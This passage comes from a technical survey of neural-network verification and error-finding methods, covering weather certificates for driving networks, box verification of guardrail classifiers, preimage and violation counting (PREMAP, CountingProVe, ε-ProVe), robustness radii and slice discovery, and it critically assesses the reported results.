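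Their most interesting result is for the urban-road network trained only on clear weather. Its average deviation was 0.69 of the tolerance with fully rendered fog and 0.37 with low sun, so it would have passed a check of the endpoints alone. The worst deviations came at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance for fog (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 times for low sun (at s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate strengths explain why the network left its lane on every lap.

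That explanation doesn't fit their set-up, because the laps took place in fully rendered fog or low sun, where the calculated deviation was within tolerance. A problem at intermediate strengths can't have caused those failures. The average deviation must have missed something that mattered on the road, perhaps a large error in one bend or the effect of drifting into positions with no captured images. The verifier's result was correct in these two cases, but apparently for the wrong reason. The researchers have not yet run laps in the intermediate conditions to test the failures predicted there.

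The blends may not match real conditions either. A pixel-by-pixel average of a clear image and a night image with headlights on may not look like dusk. Ghalan and colleagues had a related problem with an analytic formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's fog images fairly well, but its fog affected the network much more strongly than the simulator's did. The 1.85 seconds also came from the highway laps, so the agreement on the highway is less impressive than on the urban road, where they reused the value unchanged.

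The certificate also limits only how much the weather changes the steering, so it is a more elaborate form of the constant-label property. If the network steers badly in clear weather and steers the same way in fog, the deviation is zero. Ghalan and colleagues checked that the steering was correct with a test, by driving the laps in clear weather.

### Boxes around harmful prompts

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. A program can turn a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and a verifier can check a ball around that vector. But Flinkow and colleagues warn that the ball may contain no other valid sentence. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe therefore starts from rewritten sentences. Its developers altered characters and words, had a language model paraphrase the sentence, and drew the smallest box containing the embeddings of all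 the versions. The verifier checks whether a small network gives every point in the box the right label. The box has a clearer meaning than a ball, though most of its points still don't correspond to any sentence.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen the prompts that people send to a language model and block the harmful ones. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Current methods cannot verify such a network from end to end, so the researchers verified only its final layer. This layer receives a vector x of activations, computes w·x + b, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

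They ran 10,000 prompts labelled toxic through each classifier, recorded the activations that reached the final layer, and drew boxes around them. Because the final layer is simple, interval bounds give the exact lowest score in a box, which lies at one of its corners. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box.

Kezins and colleagues found a counterexample for each of the three classifiers in every configuration, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones, and whether the threshold was normal or very cautious. They describe these counterexamples as safety holes. But a counterexample is an error only if it is an activation that some harmful prompt can produce, and the calculation doesn't check this.

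The smallest box around a set of activations can contain a counterexample even if the classifier makes no mistake on real prompts. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier blocks anything for which x1 + x2 - 0.5 is positive. It blocks both prompts, but the smallest box around them also contains (0, 0), where the value is -0.5, so that point is a counterexample. If no prompt produces activations near (0, 0), the classifier makes no mistake. When each prompt has thousands of activations, the worst corner of the box combines thousands of extremes that may never occur together. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert a counterexample back into a prompt.

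The boxes also leave out many harmful prompts. The researchers built a single box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 prompts and tested it on 100 others. Only 23 percent of the new harmful prompts fell inside, even though the box was already too large to pass verification.

As an alternative, the researchers fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated the share of each distribution above the normal threshold, which was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These shares are exact for the fitted distributions, but the fit looks poor for Llama and BERT. At the same thresholds, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful test prompts and the BERT classifier caught 86. The researchers chose the thresholds using those same prompts, which favours the classifiers, but probably not by enough to explain the gaps of 20 and 31 points between the test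 results and the calculated shares.

Kezins and colleagues have better evidence on whether real prompts are affected. Some of the toxic prompts they used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold in the study. If their labels are right, these are real errors, and a single box around all 10,000 prompts must contain them. But the researchers found them by running the classifiers on known prompts, which is ordinary testing. Counting how many of the 10,000 score below a given threshold would estimate the rate of missed prompts without any box.

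## Computing the set of inputs that fail

An engineer who wants to know which other prompts the guardrail classifiers would miss needs more than a list of the toxic prompts they have already missed. The argument that neither testing nor verification gives her more than such a list has three premises.

Neither a test run nor a single verification query ever identifies a failing subset of inputs. A test shows the classifier's answer only for the inputs tried. If the small network passes 100 tests, the tester can bound its error rate, but she can't tell from the results whether it gets any particular untried input right. A verification query returns a verdict and at most one violating input. In the box with x1 from 0.84 to 1 and x2 from 0.42 to 0.58, a verifier can return the error at (1, 0.42), but that answer doesn't show that errors fill an eighth of the box. A failing subset needs a description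 that covers untried inputs, such as "x1 is greater than 0.9". A list of wrong answers doesn't cover them, and a proof covers them only by showing that they don't fail.

A tester may notice that all the errors she has found have x1 above 0.9 and guess that the rest do too. Her guess goes beyond what the tests showed, and the next section covers descriptions of this kind. An engineer with a verifier can do better, because the second premise concerns a single query and she can run thousands. If she checks every cell of a grid, she gets a map of the errors without guessing.

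### Checking every cell of a grid

Suppose she divides the unit square into 10 by 10 cells. In each cell, she has the verifier search for an input that should be positive but has g < 0, or one that should be negative but has g ≥ 0. The verifier proves that 94 cells contain no such input. The other six form a column with x1 from 0.9 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6. Their total area is 0.06, twice that of the error triangle, so errors fill half of the column but only 3 percent of the square. Anyone can check whether a new input falls in the column, so the column is a failing subset, and the objection succeeds for this network.

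A second query for each cell, which looks for an input that the network labels correctly, would also find cells where every label is wrong. Finer grids then enclose the triangle from both sides (ignoring points exactly on the edges of cells):

| Grid | Cells without errors | Mixed cells | Cells entirely wrong | Area of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 100 × 100 | 9,670 | 60 | 270 | 0.027 to 0.033 |
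| 1,000 × 1,000 | 969,700 | 600 | 29,700 | 0.0297 to 0.0303 |

To get from the first row to the second, the engineer only needs to divide the six mixed cells, which gives her 600 new cells to query instead of 10,000.

The exact counting algorithm of Marzari and colleagues uses a verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property, and then whether any input satisfies it. If either check finds no such input, the algorithm stops dividing that region. Otherwise, it halves the region and repeats both checks on each half. The violation rate is the total size of the regions where every input violates the property, as a share of the whole input region.

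The method is slow even for two inputs. On three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took 196 to 234 minutes. On networks with the same hidden layers but five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of cells. A grid with ten divisions per input has 10^5 cells for five inputs and 10^3072 for a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Dividing only the mixed cells helps less as the number of inputs grows. In the square, the border of the error set is a line, so making the cells ten times narrower multiplies the number of mixed cells by about ten. With five inputs, the border is a four-dimensional surface, and the factor is typically about 10^4.

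Dividing the region more cleverly wouldn't remove the difficulty in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Their proof builds on the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. If the network forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1, each way of satisfying the formula corresponds to one violating input, so the two counts are equal.

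Approximating the count can be just as hard. In their later work on listing regions, Marzari and colleagues note that no fast deterministic method can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the true count unless P = NP. Such a result would be zero exactly when there are no violations, so computing it would also settle every verification query.

### Exact maps from linear pieces

Square cells fit a slanted border badly. An engineer can instead divide the input space where the network's slope changes, because the network is linear within each resulting region.

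The small network has only one bend in the unit square, at x1 = 0.9, where its second hidden unit switches on. The network labels an input negative when x1 + x2 < 1 to the left of the bend, and when x2 < 5\*x1 - 4.4 to the right. These conditions define two polygons, which together form the preimage of the negative label, the set of all inputs that the network labels negative. The preimage has an area of 0.53, and the network labels most of it correctly. Keeping only the inputs that should be positive removes the left polygon and reduces the right one to the error triangle.

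For a larger network, the same method goes through the activation patterns, the combinations of hidden units that are on and off. For each pattern, the network is a linear function, and a list of linear inequalities describes the inputs that produce the pattern. Adding the condition on the output to these inequalities gives one piece of the preimage, which is empty for many patterns. Twenty units have about a million possible patterns, but if they form a single layer with two inputs, at most 211 can occur, because 20 straight lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. Extra inputs and layers allow many more.

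A program can pass the input region through the network layer by layer and split it only at undecided units, which avoids listing patterns that never occur. Many such programs store each piece as a star set, which expresses the values in a layer as linear functions of a few variables, with linear constraints on those variables. If the variables are the original inputs, a condition on the output translates directly into a condition on the inputs. For the small network, the square splits once, at x1 = 0.9, and the condition g < 0 in the right-hand piece becomes x2 < 5\*x1 - 4.4.

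Exact maps take a long time to compute, even for small networks. As a baseline for their own method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*PREMAP*, 2024) ran an existing exact method on a network with 20 hidden units that assigns points in a square to one of four parking lots. It took about 53 minutes per label and returned between 7 and 20 polygons. On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden units each, it took an average of 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of polygons.

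### Inner and outer approximations

PREMAP saves time by bounding the preimage between two simpler sets instead of computing its exact boundary. The inner approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, while the outer approximation contains all of them and possibly others. PREMAP computes both from the linear bounds that verifiers already use.

The box with x1 from 0.84 to 1 and x2 from 0.42 to 0.58 shows how this works. Every input there should be positive, so the errors are exactly the inputs where g < 0. The pre-activation of the second hidden unit, x1 - 0.9, runs from -0.06 to 0.1. A lower line with slope 1 gives h2 ≥ x1 - 0.9, and therefore

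g ≤ x2 - 5\*x1 + 4.4.

Wherever the right-hand side is negative, g must be negative too. This proves that every input in the box with x2 < 5\*x1 - 4.4 is an error. The upper line gives h2 ≤ 0.625(x1 - 0.84), and therefore

g ≥ x2 - 2.75\*x1 + 2.15.

An input can be an error only if this lower bound is negative, so all errors satisfy x2 < 2.75\*x1 - 2.15. The inner approximation covers 12.5 percent of the box, which happens to be the whole error set, and the outer approximation covers 22.7 percent. Cutting the box at x1 = 0.9 makes the outer approximation exact too.

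PREMAP keeps the whole inequality, which describes a set of inputs, whereas a verifier answering a single query with the same bounds would keep only their smallest or largest value. The choice of slope also matters more here. With a lower line of slope 0, the upper bound on g would be x1 + x2 - 1, which is never negative in the box, so the inner approximation would be empty.

The complete procedure repeats these steps:

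1. Compute linear bounds on the output over the current region.
2. Adjust the slopes by gradient steps, so that the inner approximation becomes larger or the outer one smaller. Random samples from the region supply an estimate of the volume.
3. Choose the part of the region with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the true preimage.
4. Split that part, either at a value of one input or at the point where one unit switches on, and return to step 1 for both halves.

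The program stops when the approximation is close enough or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If it reaches the limit first, the approximation is looser but still correct.

For the parking network, PREMAP needed about 1.1 seconds per label. On average, its inner approximations used four polygons and covered 94.5 percent of the preimage, while its outer approximations were 8.1 percent too large. For the nine aircraft networks, the inner approximations on average took 10.8 seconds, used 15 polytopes and covered 90.8 percent of the preimage.

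An engineer can also narrow down where a network errs by finding regions of inputs that it always gets right. In one aircraft scenario, the aircraft carrying the network is climbing, the other aircraft is descending, and the correct advice is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, Zhang and colleagues found polytopes that fill 90.8 percent of the scenario's volume and in which the network always gives this advice, so any errors must lie in the remaining 9.2 percent.

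More inputs make the approximations harder to compute. For a controller with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, PREMAP needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75 percent of a preimage. The best way to split also depends on the task. When one input of the same controller was limited to a narrower range, splitting inputs covered 94.5 percent with two polytopes, while splitting units covered 75 percent with 226. One cut through the input region can fix the state of many units at once. But trying every possible input cut takes too much memory for images with hundreds of pixels, so PREMAP splits units for images.

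On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units, PREMAP searched for the noisy versions of an image that keep the correct label. With noise of up to 0.06 per pixel, it covered all of them in about three seconds. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75 percent. When a 4 × 4 square in the middle of the image could take any values, it covered only 43 percent after more than eight minutes.

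For another query on a digit classifier, with noise up to 0.04, a leading verifier returned "unknown" after more than four minutes. PREMAP took three seconds and reported two polytopes that covered 100 percent of the region, but it measured this coverage with random samples. In a 784-dimensional ball, an uncovered part could be too small for any sample to hit and still contain errors, like those near random points on the 500-dimensional sphere. PREMAP therefore proved the classifier correct within the polytopes, but not across the whole region, as the query required.

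### Patches on photographs

The original PREMAP scaled poorly to convolutional networks, the standard design for photographs, because they have so many units. The first layer of one such network for 32 by 32 pixel photographs has 28,800 units. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster successor, PREMAP2. It chooses which units to split by how much each split should tighten the bounds, and draws new samples when a region has too few left. It also carries the consequences of each split back to earlier layers.

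The tests of PREMAP and PREMAP2 used traffic signs partly hidden by a rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, representing a sticker or a patch of sunlight. Every pixel in the patch could take any colour, so the largest patches had 108 varying inputs, three per pixel. Each method had ten minutes to cover at least 90 percent of the patch contents that leave the label unchanged. PREMAP succeeded in 36 percent of cases with the convolutional network and PREMAP2 in 70 percent. A competing method that splits only inputs succeeded in 13 percent.

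A list of polytopes in 108 dimensions is easy for a computer to check but hard for a person to understand. Björklund and colleagues got a more readable result by moving a 4 × 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and estimating, at each position, the share of patch contents that would change the label. This share was slightly higher near the digit 5, and the approximation was also hardest to compute there, probably because other speed-limit signs differ only in the first digit. The result shows where damage to the sign is risky, but a changed label there is not necessarily an error, because a patch that hides the digit may also leave a human unable to read the sign.

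### Counting and listing with random samples

Someone who needs only the size of the violating set can avoid mapping it. CountingProVe, the approximate method of Marzari and colleagues, estimates the violation rate by repeatedly throwing away half of the problem:

1. Sample some violating inputs and find the median of one of their coordinates.
2. Split the region at that median, so that each side contains about half of the violations.
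3. Toss a coin to choose a side, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the remaining region is small enough for an exact count, then double the counted volume once for every split.

In the small network, the line x1 = 0.971 splits the error triangle in half. Each side contains errors with an area of 0.015, and doubling that gives the correct value of 0.03. A bad split at x1 = 0.95 would give an estimate of 0.015 from the left side and 0.045 from the right. Both are wrong, but their average is still 0.03, because the coin toss keeps each violation with probability 1/2 and those kept count double.

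The estimates are right on average, so it is rare for all of them to be too high. The method runs the procedure 350 times, divides each estimate by 2^0.02 (about 1.014) and keeps the smallest result. The probability that this result exceeds the true rate is at most 2^-7, or 0.8 percent. Bad splits loosen this lower bound, but the 0.8 percent limit still holds. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

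For one of the networks with two inputs, CountingProVe placed the failure rate between 19.7 and 22.6 percent, and the true rate was 20.78 percent. This took 42 minutes, compared with 234 for the exact count. CountingProVe also finished on networks where the exact count had not. It took five hours with ten inputs and about four hours on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. On ACAS Xu network 2.1, it found that between 0.45 and 5.01 percent of inputs violate the rule about distant, slow aircraft.

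Plain sampling does much better on this network. As a comparison for their later method, Marzari and colleagues drew a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, and 99.25 percent of them satisfied the same rule. That puts the violation rate at 0.75 percent, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe took hours to produce an interval more than a hundred times as wide, and its guarantee is also probabilistic. It may do better when violations are too rare for random sampling to find, but it also has to find some violations to choose good splits.

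Sampling alone doesn't show where the violations are, so the later method, ε-ProVe, returns to boxes but replaces the verifier with 3,500 random inputs per box. If all of them satisfy the property, it lists the box as safe. If all violate it, it lists the box as unsafe. Otherwise, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size.

The guarantee follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three. If more than 0.5 percent of a box violated the property, the probability that none of the 3,500 inputs would be a violation is at most 0.995^3500, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the confidence that none of the safe boxes exceeds that limit is more than 99.9 percent.

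Giving up certainty makes the method very fast. For a two-input network on which the exact count took 234 minutes, ε-ProVe listed 335 safe boxes in 0.4 seconds. The boxes covered 78.5 percent of the square, close to the 79.1 percent that was actually safe. A robot-navigation network with 22 inputs took about a minute. For two other networks, the method found the whole region safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed both results.

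On ACAS Xu network 2.1, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes, which covered 97.47 percent of the region. The remaining 2.53 percent is a candidate for a failing subset. Violations make up 0.75 percent of the whole region, and would make up 30 percent of the remainder if it contained all of them. But the guarantee allows violations in up to 0.5 percent of each safe box, so the safe boxes could contain violations amounting to 0.49 percent of the region, or about two thirds of the total. Even then, the rate of violations in the remainder would be more than ten times the overall rate.

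### Weighting the regions by use

All these volumes treat every input as equally likely. A map becomes an error rate only when someone adds the operational distribution. For a region divided into cells,

error rate = sum over all cells of (probability of the cell) × (share of its inputs that are errors).

Each cell's share of errors is calculated using the operational distribution inside that cell. Whatever that distribution is, the share is 0 in cells the verifier shows to be clean and 1 in cells it shows to be entirely wrong. In mixed cells, it can be anything between 0 and 1. The 100 × 100 grid therefore bounds the small network's error rate between 2.7 and 3.3 percent for a user with uniform inputs, and between 27 and 33 percent for one whose inputs are uniform over the strip where x1 exceeds 0.9. For a user with no inputs in the strip, the bound is exactly zero. No user has to rerun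 the verifier, because the map stays the same and only the weights on its cells change.

Zhao and colleagues used this kind of sum for their grid of 250 × 250 cells. They estimated each cell's probability from operational data and its error rate by sampling inside it, so their result is an estimate, not a proved bound. It also relies on their majority-vote labels for empty cells, so an empty cell where the classifier is wrong everywhere would count as error-free.

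PREMAP2 accepts weights too. It draws uniform samples and multiplies each one by a weight proportional to its probability in use. This becomes inaccurate when a few samples carry most of the weight, which Björklund and colleagues check with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the user whose inputs are uniform over the strip, a tenth of the samples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so only 200 of the 2,000 samples count.

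The effect was visible in a test on two small networks that predict whether a person has a high income. For the network with two hidden units, PREMAP2 could split both units and compute the preimage exactly. It estimated that this network predicts a high income for 69.5 percent of men, but the estimate varied by about 1.5 percentage points between runs because the effective sample size was only 7 percent of the number of samples drawn. For the network with 15 hidden units, PREMAP2 bounded the share between 66.9 and 68.5 percent for men and between 51.1 and 53.2 percent for women. Both networks were trained without information about sex. In such results, the description of the region is proved, but its weight is a statistical estimate subject to sampling error.

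### Small robustness radii as a warning

Looking for a property of each new input that makes an error more likely takes less computation than finding the whole set of inputs that fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed the robustness radius, the largest distance from the input within which the network keeps the same label. Computing it takes repeated verification queries but no reference label, so an engineer can do it while the classifier is in use.

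The average radius was larger for correctly classified test images than for wrongly classified ones in all 34 networks, which were trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. In one digit classifier, it was 0.0227 for correct images and 0.0056 for errors. Each average covers only ten images, so the evidence is weaker than the number of networks suggests. The difference remained in the few networks tested with 100 images of each kind.

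Rejecting every image with a radius below 0.01 caught 75 of the first 100 errors made by a convolutional digit classifier with 98.62 percent accuracy. It also rejected 3 of the first 100 correctly classified images. In a second sample, chosen at random, it rejected 80 errors and 4 correctly classified images. Applied to 10,000 images with 138 errors, the rates from the first sample would reject about 104 errors and 296 correctly classified images. The error rate among the accepted images would fall from 1.38 to about 0.36 percent. Roughly one in four of the rejected images would be an error, which is about nineteen times the overall error rate.

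A small radius was a weaker sign of error for photographs. On a network with 73.66 percent accuracy, the average radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0009 for misclassified ones. Exact verification was also slow, taking 11 seconds per query on a network with only 100 units, so Liu and colleagues used faster bounds that underestimate the radius.

Errors in the small network tend to have small radii because they lie in a thin triangle along the network's border. Their average radius is about 0.03, compared with about 0.17 for inputs that should be negative, all of which the network labels correctly. But a rule that rejects inputs with small radii would accept the error at (0.98, 0.2) and reject the correctly labelled input (0.5, 0.51), whose radius is a tenth as large. The rule would also miss errors deep inside a large, wrongly labelled region, because their radii would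 be large.

### A map of labels and a map of errors

Except for the radius, all the methods in this section take a condition on the output as given and find the inputs that meet or violate it. The results identify errors only if the condition expresses the right answer. For the small network, the preimage of "negative" has an area of 0.53, and we need the reference rule to separate the 0.50 that is right from the 0.03 that is wrong. A query that checks whether the label is constant in each cell doesn't need this rule, but on a fine grid it would pass cells inside the error triangle, just as the local robustness query passed a ball there.

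A written rule doesn't always solve this. The violation rates for ACAS Xu aren't error rates, because the rule about distant, slow aircraft forbids behaviour that turned out to be acceptable. For photographs, there is usually no written rule. Liu and colleagues define a form of global robustness that covers every correctly classified input, but say it can hardly be verified, partly because nobody has the function that supplies the correct labels.

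Some networks have an extra label for inputs that belong to none of their categories. Björklund and colleagues took such a network with two inputs and bounded the region it accepts as ordinary, computing an inner bound in 6.9 seconds and an outer bound in 2.9 seconds. The network certainly accepts every input within the inner bound and certainly rejects every input beyond the outer one, so only a narrow band between them is undecided. These bounds don't show whether the network accepts the right inputs.

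The methods that compute exact maps of a classifier's errors work best when a computer can evaluate the reference rule for every input, which is also when the classifier is least needed. A user can then detect each error by comparing the network's answer with the rule, or use the rule in place of the network. The map still shows how large the error set is and which conditions lead to errors, and it can help find regions where the network can safely replace a slower calculation.

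In at least some cases, conditions on the inputs can be written in a form that people can read. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a network for detecting one type of fault in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The network has ten hidden units. Its input is a histogram of sudden changes in friction, and its four labels are "no fault" and three degrees of urgency.

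Longuet and colleagues examined the histograms of known cases and wrote conditions for each label by hand. For the least urgent fault, every bar must stay below a stated height, and the sum of the bars, each multiplied by its position, must lie between 1.32 and 1.83. The verifier Marabou then proved that the network assigns that label to every histogram that meets these conditions, including histograms not yet observed. The conditions left out 11 percent of the known cases. They found similar conditions for "no fault" and for the most urgent fault, but none for the middle degree of urgency or for any label of a second network.

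The proof establishes which label the network gives, but the engineers still need to know the correct label for the wheel. If they learned that a healthy wheel can produce a histogram that meets the conditions for the least urgent fault, they would know that the network is certain to misclassify that histogram. They could learn this only from data about wheels, because the proof covers only the network.

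## Finding groups of data with high error rates

A tester can guess from the errors she finds that the small network fails where x1 is above 0.9. She needs only labelled inputs to do this, not a written rule or a verifier. Slice discovery methods automate such guesses. They search labelled data for groups on which a classifier errs unusually often, then describe each group so that people can recognise its members in new data.

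### What counts as an error slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, call a group S an error slice if the classifier's average loss on it exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin m:

E[loss | S] > E[loss] + m.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss over any set of data is the error rate on that set. A group with a high error rate should also be as coherent as possible, meaning its members share something a person can name, such as being photographs taken at night.

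For the small network, the strip where x1 is above 0.9 is an error slice for any margin below 27 percentage points, since its error rate is 30 percent against 3 percent overall. The network labels the other 70 percent of the strip correctly, so the strip is not the same as the error set. Slices of photographs can have an even higher share of correct labels. In one standard test case, a classifier that tells land birds from water birds has learned to rely on the background, and the slice to find is land birds over water. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report in *CB-SLICE* that about 80 percent of these images get the right label.

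Adding the network's output to a description can narrow a slice without any reference label. Inside the strip, the network outputs "negative" on an area of 0.035 and is wrong on an area of 0.03, so the slice "x1 above 0.9 and network output negative" has an error rate of 86 percent. A description that includes the correct label is harder to use. For a classifier that detects blond hair, "men with blond hair" is a well-known error slice, but applying that description to a new photograph requires first deciding whether the hair is blond.

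### From labelled images to a description

If inputs have named features, such as x1 and x2 or a patient's age, a program can search through conditions on those features. Photographs have only pixels. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, proposed a procedure for them that several later methods adapt:

1. Embed the data. A pretrained network turns each labelled image into a vector, so that images with similar content get nearby vectors. Domino uses a network trained on images and text together, which also gives every sentence a vector in the same space.
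2. Group the images by their vectors, their reference labels and the classifier's predictions.
3. Describe each group with a sentence whose vector lies close to those of the group.

A user then has to test the description by collecting new images that match it and measuring the classifier's error rate on them. The images in the first step must also be ones the classifier did not train on, because it makes few mistakes on its training images.

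For the second step, Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups. Each group j has a weight w_j, a bell-shaped distribution of vectors u, and its own frequencies of reference labels y and predicted labels ŷ. The fit chooses all of these to maximise

Σ_i log Σ_j w_j × P(u_i | j) × [P(y_i | j) × P(ŷ_i | j)]^γ.

With γ = 0, the program groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ makes it favour groups whose members share the same kind of mistake. Suppose a bird detector outputs "bird" for a photograph of an empty sky, and the photograph's vector fits two equally weighted groups equally well. In both groups, 90 percent of the images contain no bird, but the detector outputs "bird" for 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. With γ = 1, the bracket is 0.81 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, so the photograph is nine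 times as likely to belong to the first. With γ = 10, the ratio is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the slices by making a subgroup rare in the training data, correlating the label with something irrelevant, or giving a subgroup many wrong labels. Domino found 36 percent of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35 percent of cases.

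### Grouping by neighbours

A mixture model finds coherent groups only indirectly. Yu and colleagues instead measure coherence and maximise it directly. They link each image to the k images whose vectors are nearest to its own. The manifold compactness of a slice is the average number of these k neighbours that are also in the slice, taken over all the images in it.

Their program gives each of the n images a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

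Σ_i w_i × loss_i + λ × Σ_i Σ_j w_i × w_j × q_ij,

with the weights adding up to at most a fixed share of n. The images with the largest weights form the slice. With λ = 0, the program would simply pick the images with the highest loss. When Yu and colleagues did this for faces with blond hair, they could hardly see a common pattern. With the second term, the sampled faces were all men, and the classifier's accuracy on the slice was 33.8 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for all blond faces.

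Four methods were compared on 886 test cases from the Domino benchmark. The score, precision at 10, is the share of planted-slice members among the ten examples that a method most confidently assigns to a slice.

| Method | Correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

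Their method also has the highest compactness in every column, but this is weak evidence because no other method was trying to maximise it.

Precision at 10 doesn't show how much of a slice a method has found. If the planted slice is "x1 above 0.9", a method that returns only inputs with x1 above 0.99 scores 100 percent, though its group contains 19 percent of the errors. *GH-ESD* (2025) says researchers rarely measure what a method misses because people can describe slices broadly or narrowly. A found slice may cover half of a planted one or merge two of them, so the measured share depends on how the researcher matches found slices to planted ones.

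### Grouping by concepts

Konforti and colleagues wanted descriptions that reflect how the classifier reaches its answer, so they used concept bottleneck models. These models first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then compute the label from those concepts alone. A user can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the label changes.

CB-SLICE finds the concepts that, when altered, most change the label probabilities of the misclassified images. It then groups the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, using a mixture model that favours groups with the same true and predicted concepts. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that would most change an image's membership if altered.

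The researchers compared the method with five others on four datasets, each with two planted slices. The version whose concept and label parts were trained together had a precision at 10 of 0.83 on the bird photographs, compared with 0.62 for Domino, the best of the other methods. It scored 0.84 on faces, against Domino's 0.64, and 0.91 on photographs of cats and dogs, against Domino's 0.86. On pairs of digits to be added, it scored 1.0, and the next best method scored 0.5.

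These tests suit the method unusually well because, in every dataset, the list of concepts already included the attributes that define the planted slices, such as the bird's background. The method also groups only misclassified images, so each group has an error rate of 100 percent. To learn how often the classifier fails on "land birds over water", a user has to find all the images that fit the description, including the ones the classifier gets right.

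CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted. In one group of digit pairs, the model read the 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 instead of 6. Such findings have no known answer to score against, and Konforti and colleagues present them only as examples.

### Adding reports and human answers

In medicine, an image often comes with a written report and technical data. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, turned all three into vectors for chest X-rays and grouped them in Domino's way. They planted one failure of each type, repeated each experiment 100 times with 300 test images, and again measured precision at 10:

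| Data used | Correlation with medical devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels in front views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and technical data | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and technical data | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Technical data only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, ungrouped | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The 0.909 for technical data is unsurprising because those data record the direction of the view. When labels were wrong, grouping by image alone did no better than taking all the errors together, and grouping by technical data produced no valid slice in more than half of the runs.

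The scores are also higher because the researchers knew which group they were looking for. The planted group made up 20 percent of each test set, and the researchers reported whichever of up to five groups matched it best. The best of five random lists of ten images would score about 0.35 on average. A hospital looking for an unknown failure could not choose the best group this way.

A trained classifier may also fail on groups other than the planted slices, and a method gets no credit for finding those groups in any of these benchmarks. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore included simulated classifiers whose other errors were random, which makes the score easier to interpret but the test less like a real search. Every planted slice also has a label already recorded in the data, whereas the failures a user most needs help with may have none.

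Someone who already suspects a pattern can ask people to help define it. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied groups of online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. A program picks a comment, an annotator says whether it belongs to the group, and the program retrains a small classifier that predicts group membership from the internal activations of Llama 3.1, a language model. Picking the comments this classifier was least certain about worked better than picking at random. For the group readers had marked "disagree", one version reached 85.8 percent accuracy with answers for 250 of 12,504 comments.

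That figure measures how well the program recognises members of the group, not how often a toxicity classifier errs on them. It also depends on the group's size. If a fifth of comments belonged to the group, a program that always answered "no" would be 80 percent accurate.

### Groups that look bad by chance

A program that searches many groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors have nothing to do with the groups. Take a classifier with an error rate of 3 percent, and suppose a tester sorts her inputs by 200 irrelevant properties, each of which picks out 100 inputs at random. She flags any group with seven or more errors, which is more than twice the overall rate. The probability of at least seven errors in one group is 3.1 percent, so she can expect

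200 × 0.031 ≈ 6.2

false alarms. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.8 percent. She could find a plausible story for several of them.

Retesting the flagged groups on labelled inputs that were not used in the search removes most false alarms. With 100 new inputs per group and the same rule, only about 0.2 of the 6.2 false alarms should remain. The strip where x1 is above 0.9 will almost certainly be flagged both times, since it has about 30 errors per 100 inputs. But a group with a true error rate of 8 percent has only about a 50 percent chance of being flagged both times, so a strict check also discards some groups that do have high error rates.

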